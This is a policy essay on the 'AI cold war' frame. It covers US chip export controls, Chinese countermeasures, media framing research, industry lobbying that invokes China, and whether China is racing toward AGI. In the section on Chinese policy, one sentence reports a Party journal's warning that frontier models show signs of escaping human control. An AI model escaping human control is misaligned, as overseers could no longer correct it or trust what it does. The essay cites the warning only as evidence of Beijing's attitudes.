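On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration banned the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. As *High Technology Competition* describes, the rules also barred Americans from helping Chinese companies make advanced chips, and covered foreign products made with American technology. Nvidia could no longer ship China its A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models.

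The commission had supplied part of the reasoning in *Technology Protection*, where it argued that export controls should slow a rival's efforts to build its own industry as well as keep sensitive goods from it. The commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to refuse nearly all licences for the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Dutch had already been withholding the best of these machines from China since 2019.

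The administration went much further than the commission on the chips themselves. The export-control chapter of NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would damage American industry. For high-end AI chips, it proposed only a ban on use in mass surveillance and reports to the government on sales to China. Three weeks before the new rules, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying "a couple of generations ahead", the goal the commission had recommended, was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference of Schmidt's successor project, which shows how close the administration was to the commission's circle even as it abandoned that goal.

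The commission had also wanted to bring the allies along, but Washington acted first and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands afterwards. The commission had thought that many allies lacked the legal power to impose their own controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025) found that they generally had it, so any reluctance was at least partly political.

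The first version of the rules had a major loophole. Nvidia sold China slightly slower chips that the Commerce Department judged "nearly comparable" for training models, according to a CSIS paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). Washington widened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024 and January 2025.

### One frame, opposite policies

In its last days, the Biden administration also issued a rule that capped exports of AI chips to most of the world. Trump's officials withdrew it in May 2025, and in July they published an AI Action Plan that proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. They argued that these countries would otherwise buy from America's rivals. They also likened the AI race to the space race, a comparison the NSCAI had rejected.

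Biden's officials wanted to protect the American lead by keeping chips scarce, while Trump's wanted to protect it by making other countries depend on American chips. The original Cold War offers a precedent for each approach, so accepting the comparison doesn't tell a policymaker which to choose. The United States and its allies embargoed technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949, while the Marshall Plan tied Western Europe to the American economy.

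The Action Plan kept the controls on China and called for stricter enforcement, but the administration's decisions were less consistent. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, then allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". In December Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

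Ten days later he signed a defence law that moved policy in the opposite direction, restricting American investment in Chinese technology and barring the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's models. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, counted decoupling among the law's main effects. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, including one for a new steering committee of senior Pentagon officials. Congress still passes AI law mainly through the annual defence bill, the route Bajraktari chose in 2021.

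The language has hardened since the commission's day. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 4* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, called for an overhaul of American education, arguing that China was already waging such a war. Rivalry with China also limits how far the White House will go in regulating AI at home. In November 2026 Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*. By 4 December members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

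Diplomacy has produced much less than the commission hoped. American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and had not held a second round when Biden left office. In November 2024, however, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, one of the commission's specific requests. Trade took priority under Trump. When he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, the two governments agreed to a truce that covered tariffs and suspended some of their newest export restrictions for a year, including Chinese limits on rare earths, but set no rules for AI.

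### Beijing's answer and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Chinese officials routinely respond to American restrictions by accusing Washington of a "Cold War mentality". The Chinese embassy used the phrase against the CHIPS Act in 2022. In a 2023 proposal for global AI governance, Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. The complaint serves China's interests by presenting any limit on Chinese companies as prejudice. Beijing has also imposed its own export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths.

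Critics of American policy go further, arguing that each side's precautions confirm the other's fears, so that believing in a cold war helps to bring one about. The best evidence comes from chipmaking tools. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* concluded that broad American controls had "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American equipment, because Chinese chipmakers no longer trusted their suppliers. Another CSIS paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, points out that China's drive for self-reliance in these tools began long before the controls expanded.

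The two findings are compatible. Beijing already wanted a domestic industry, and the American controls made it easier to build. Chinese chipmakers had little commercial reason to buy inferior local tools while better foreign ones were available. The controls gave them a reason, and gave Chinese toolmakers customers they had struggled to win. In 2025, China's limits on rare earths similarly strengthened the case in Washington for mines and magnet factories outside China.

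The fears have also outlasted some of the measures that contributed to them. When the US let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China in summer 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged local companies from buying it.

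## How the press and AI companies spread the frame

Talk of a contest over AI was common in the press before Lee, Wired or the NSCAI took it up. *Mainframes* (2020), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. It looked for descriptions of AI as a race between governments or companies, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its AI plan.

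Most of these writers used the language to explain the state of the world. A growing share either criticised it or used it to press for change, especially in Defense One, which prints opinion as well as news. The Americans who most often used it to press for change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Pentagon. The foreigners who did so came mostly from the French and Russian governments, though an English-language sample would miss much of what Chinese officials say at home.

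A later, larger search, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI in 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. It recorded 1,702 uses of competition language, 728 of them in 2020. The high count that year mostly reflects the boom in AI coverage. About 1.3 per cent of AI articles in 2020 used competition language, roughly the average for the whole period. Most of the rest were plain reports, many of them about company finances.

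The biggest source was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases for a fee. It carried 380 of the 1,702 uses, compared with 105 in The New York Times and 22 in Wired. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for about 30 per cent of the total. Many of these releases were probably about ordinary business rivalry, since the researchers searched for words such as "battle" and "competition" close to a mention of AI. For the same reason, their totals do not measure how often anyone invoked the Cold War.

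He and Heeks searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the exact phrase. They dropped papers about business management or Russia and kept 62 publications. Their method is good for finding out what scholars argue about an "AI cold war", but it cannot show how common the phrase is. It also favours authors who thought the phrase worth discussing, many of them critics. Outside academia, they found too many documents to search systematically, so they chose prominent ones.

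Newer research covers the tone of the news rather than the phrase "AI Cold War". *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the implied lesson of 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles stressed caution more and collaboration less than those from the other regions. Most of the difference arose because North American news is gloomier in general, so it is weak evidence of special alarm about AI, let alone about China.

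### From headlines to committee rooms

The comparison drew criticism as early as July 2019, when The Intercept mocked an article that had asked whether "another Sputnik moment is around the corner". The Intercept complained that such stories turn the Cold War into a battle of innovators.

By late 2020 the claim was circulating in Europe. In their Hertie School paper, Bryson and Malikova found it in Politico and The Economist and at policy conferences. That September the French commentator Laurent Alexandre told a committee of the Council of Europe's assembly that China and the United States were already fighting a third world war, a technological one, while Europe philosophised about ethics.

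In May 2021 the political scientist Denise Garcia published "Stop the emerging AI cold war" in Nature, warning that the rivalry would undermine efforts to agree on global rules. Like the Wired essay, her article opposed a cold war under a headline that implied one had begun. The phrase was appearing in business advice by September 2023, when the investor Hemant Taneja and the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria published "AI and the New Digital Cold War" in Harvard Business Review.

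DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, resembled Sputnik more than China's 2017 plan had, because anyone could download it and see what it did. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump described it as a wake-up call. The comparison was still imperfect, since DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips.

Five months later, John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened a hearing by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead the future of AI. "We are in a new Cold War," he said (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). One of his witnesses, Beall (2025), testified that letting Chinese military researchers buy and download American technology would have been "unthinkable during the Cold War". Moolenaar's policy framework, published by the committee, also follows the logic of blocs, since it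 would require countries that benefit from American AI to refuse Chinese military agreements and bases.

Members of Congress now routinely use the milder language of a race. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes a Republican, Blake Moore, who worried that members "just keep saying it" without a strategy. Andy Barr cited the race as a reason to burn more coal for data centres, Brett Guthrie to support a bill waiving environmental rules for mineral refineries, and the Democrat Gregory Meeks to support limits on chip sales. Roll Call dates the argument to the autumn of 2016, earlier than most histories do, when Senator Ted Cruz was warning about losing AI leadership to China and Russia.

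Voters seem less convinced. In a spring 2025 RAND survey cited by Roll Call, 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as critical. The pollster Dan Cassino told Roll Call that the race might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans, but he doubted that voters would accept higher energy prices for national security. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

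### Rivalry as a lobbying argument

Technology companies were citing Chinese competition to argue against restrictions before the Wired headline appeared. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the fullest account of this lobbying, notes that two years earlier he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government.

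Sam Altman of OpenAI had gone further in private in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. He told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

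In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but he objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the veto does not show that the argument about China worked.

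On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The company was still arguing for winning in March 2026, when its head of policy told a House subcommittee that this required "a whole-of-government approach", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (2026).

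OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 submission to the White House, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every policy proposal. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted work. The administration's AI Action Plan adopted the first two and left out copyright.

The same argument failed that summer. Lobbyists wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and Lawfare quotes one of them warning that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, but Trump pursued much the same aim by executive order in December. By then OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz had helped launch a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would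 help China "gain global AI superiority".

Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chips and warns that China could otherwise overtake the United States "economically and militarily". Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits its company, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. People also move between the companies and the government. Tarun Chhabra, one of the people behind Biden's chip controls according to Transformer, was Anthropic's head of national security when he testified to the Senate in December 2025 (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

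### Commercial interest and real danger

Bryson and Malikova suspected a commercial motive because they noticed the claim spreading in Europe in the months before December 2020, when the European Commission proposed two laws to restrain large technology companies. That autumn, a leaked document had shown that Google was planning a campaign against European lawmakers. The evidence is circumstantial, and they accept that many people who speak of an AI cold war have real security concerns. Malikova worked for the Commission's competition department, so she had a professional interest in the success of such laws.

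Transformer has firmer evidence, because it can match advertisements and submissions to the policies their sponsors wanted. But its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, which, under an earlier name, also funded CSET, has close links with Anthropic, as Transformer discloses.

People with a motive to warn about Chinese AI may still be right. The Chinese military is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare", and He and Heeks quote Chinese military writers who describe AI as "a focal point in major power competition". Armies can also use civilian AI, so the Pentagon cannot wait for a clearly military product before it worries. But He and Heeks also cite a review of Chinese-language articles in which most of the country's defence experts saw serious obstacles to military AI and expected the United States to stay ahead.

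Few of the companies' requests have much to do with the Chinese military. The threat from that military is a fairly direct argument for limiting sales of advanced chips, but a much weaker one for letting OpenAI train on copyrighted books. It is almost no argument for exempting the company from safety tests, since an unsafe model is a risk to the country that builds it. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use it "to unlock" policies that need to be judged on their own merits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that talk of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home.

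### Is China racing?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as arguing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. In The Wire China (2025), he and Kristy Loke wrote that the actual race to AGI was between American companies, that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was near, and that China's leaders had not made it a national target.

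Chinese policy mostly supports this. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. The spending gap is also very large. American technology companies planned to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026, according to the sources behind Chan's testimony to Congress that April. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, planned to spend just over $50 billion over three years.

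Chinese companies do say that they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said it is the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Official language has shifted too. The five-year plan of March 2026 cautiously promises to explore paths to general AI. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*). Officials would be unlikely to publish that if they thought advanced AI was a distant fantasy. But the essay warns about the technology rather than calling for China to build it first, so it weakens Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of Chinese scepticism more than it weakens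 his denial of a race.

He also probably overstates how Western the story is. Bryson and Malikova found versions in the Chinese media that cast the United States as the villain. The scholar Jinghan Zeng, whom He and Heeks cite, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments and companies.

Much of the dispute comes from using "race" to mean both a contest to reach AGI first and a broader competition to lead in AI. China has openly aimed to lead the world in AI since its 2017 plan, which makes it a race in the ordinary sense, but there is no good evidence of a Chinese state project to reach AGI before the Americans. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. That is closer to the facts than a single race or none, provided the race between the superpowers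 is about more than AGI. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) likewise describes competition in many fields at once, with the two countries on different paths.

American planners might reply that results matter more than intentions. AEI, a Washington think tank, reported that Stanford researchers had concluded in April 2026 that China "appears to have nearly erased any US lead". But even the hawkish Mahmood (2026), who told Congress that month that China meant to overtake the United States by 2030, thought its ambitions exceeded its abilities because it was short of capital, talent and chips.

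### Countries outside the two blocs

Bryson and Malikova tested the idea of two AI powers by listing companies that had filed at least two international AI patents in 2019 and adding up their patents and market values. The European Union and its close partners were level with China in patents. The rest of the world, which includes Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, was ahead of Europe and China combined on both measures, and the United States was ahead of everyone else combined.

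He and Heeks give the market values as $1.5 billion for China and $9.8 billion for the United States, which cannot be right, since Apple alone was worth nearly $2 trillion at the time. The original chart is in thousands of euros, so the totals are almost certainly €1.5 trillion and €9.8 trillion. The error doesn't change the ratio.

These figures show one giant rather than two, but they are a crude measure. Apple's value comes mainly from phones, and Huawei has no market value in the data because it isn't publicly traded. The situation has also changed since 2020. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents, starts from the premise that the world is "increasingly bipolar" and examines whether Europe is an independent pole, an American partner or a follower.

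The two-bloc picture is most accurate for the models, since nearly all the leading ones are American or Chinese. It describes the hardware poorly, because American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and machines from the Netherlands. Those suppliers have their own interests, and He and Heeks note that even Japan and South Korea have been reluctant to fully support American controls on China.

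The cold war frame also leaves out countries with other priorities. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is mainly about development, local skills and cooperation within Africa. He and Heeks found very little research on how poorer countries see the supposed cold war. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) predicts that rising military budgets will help smaller countries build AI industries, as more governments come to see dependence on foreign suppliers as a danger. It argues that the likely result is a world of several AI powers, probably a fragmented one.

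Defenders of the comparison can answer that the first Cold War had non-aligned countries too. Historians cited by He and Heeks describe how governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America avoided a simple choice between the superpowers. In the 1950s, for example, India built steelworks with Soviet, West German and British help. A government that runs Chinese models on American chips is doing something similar.
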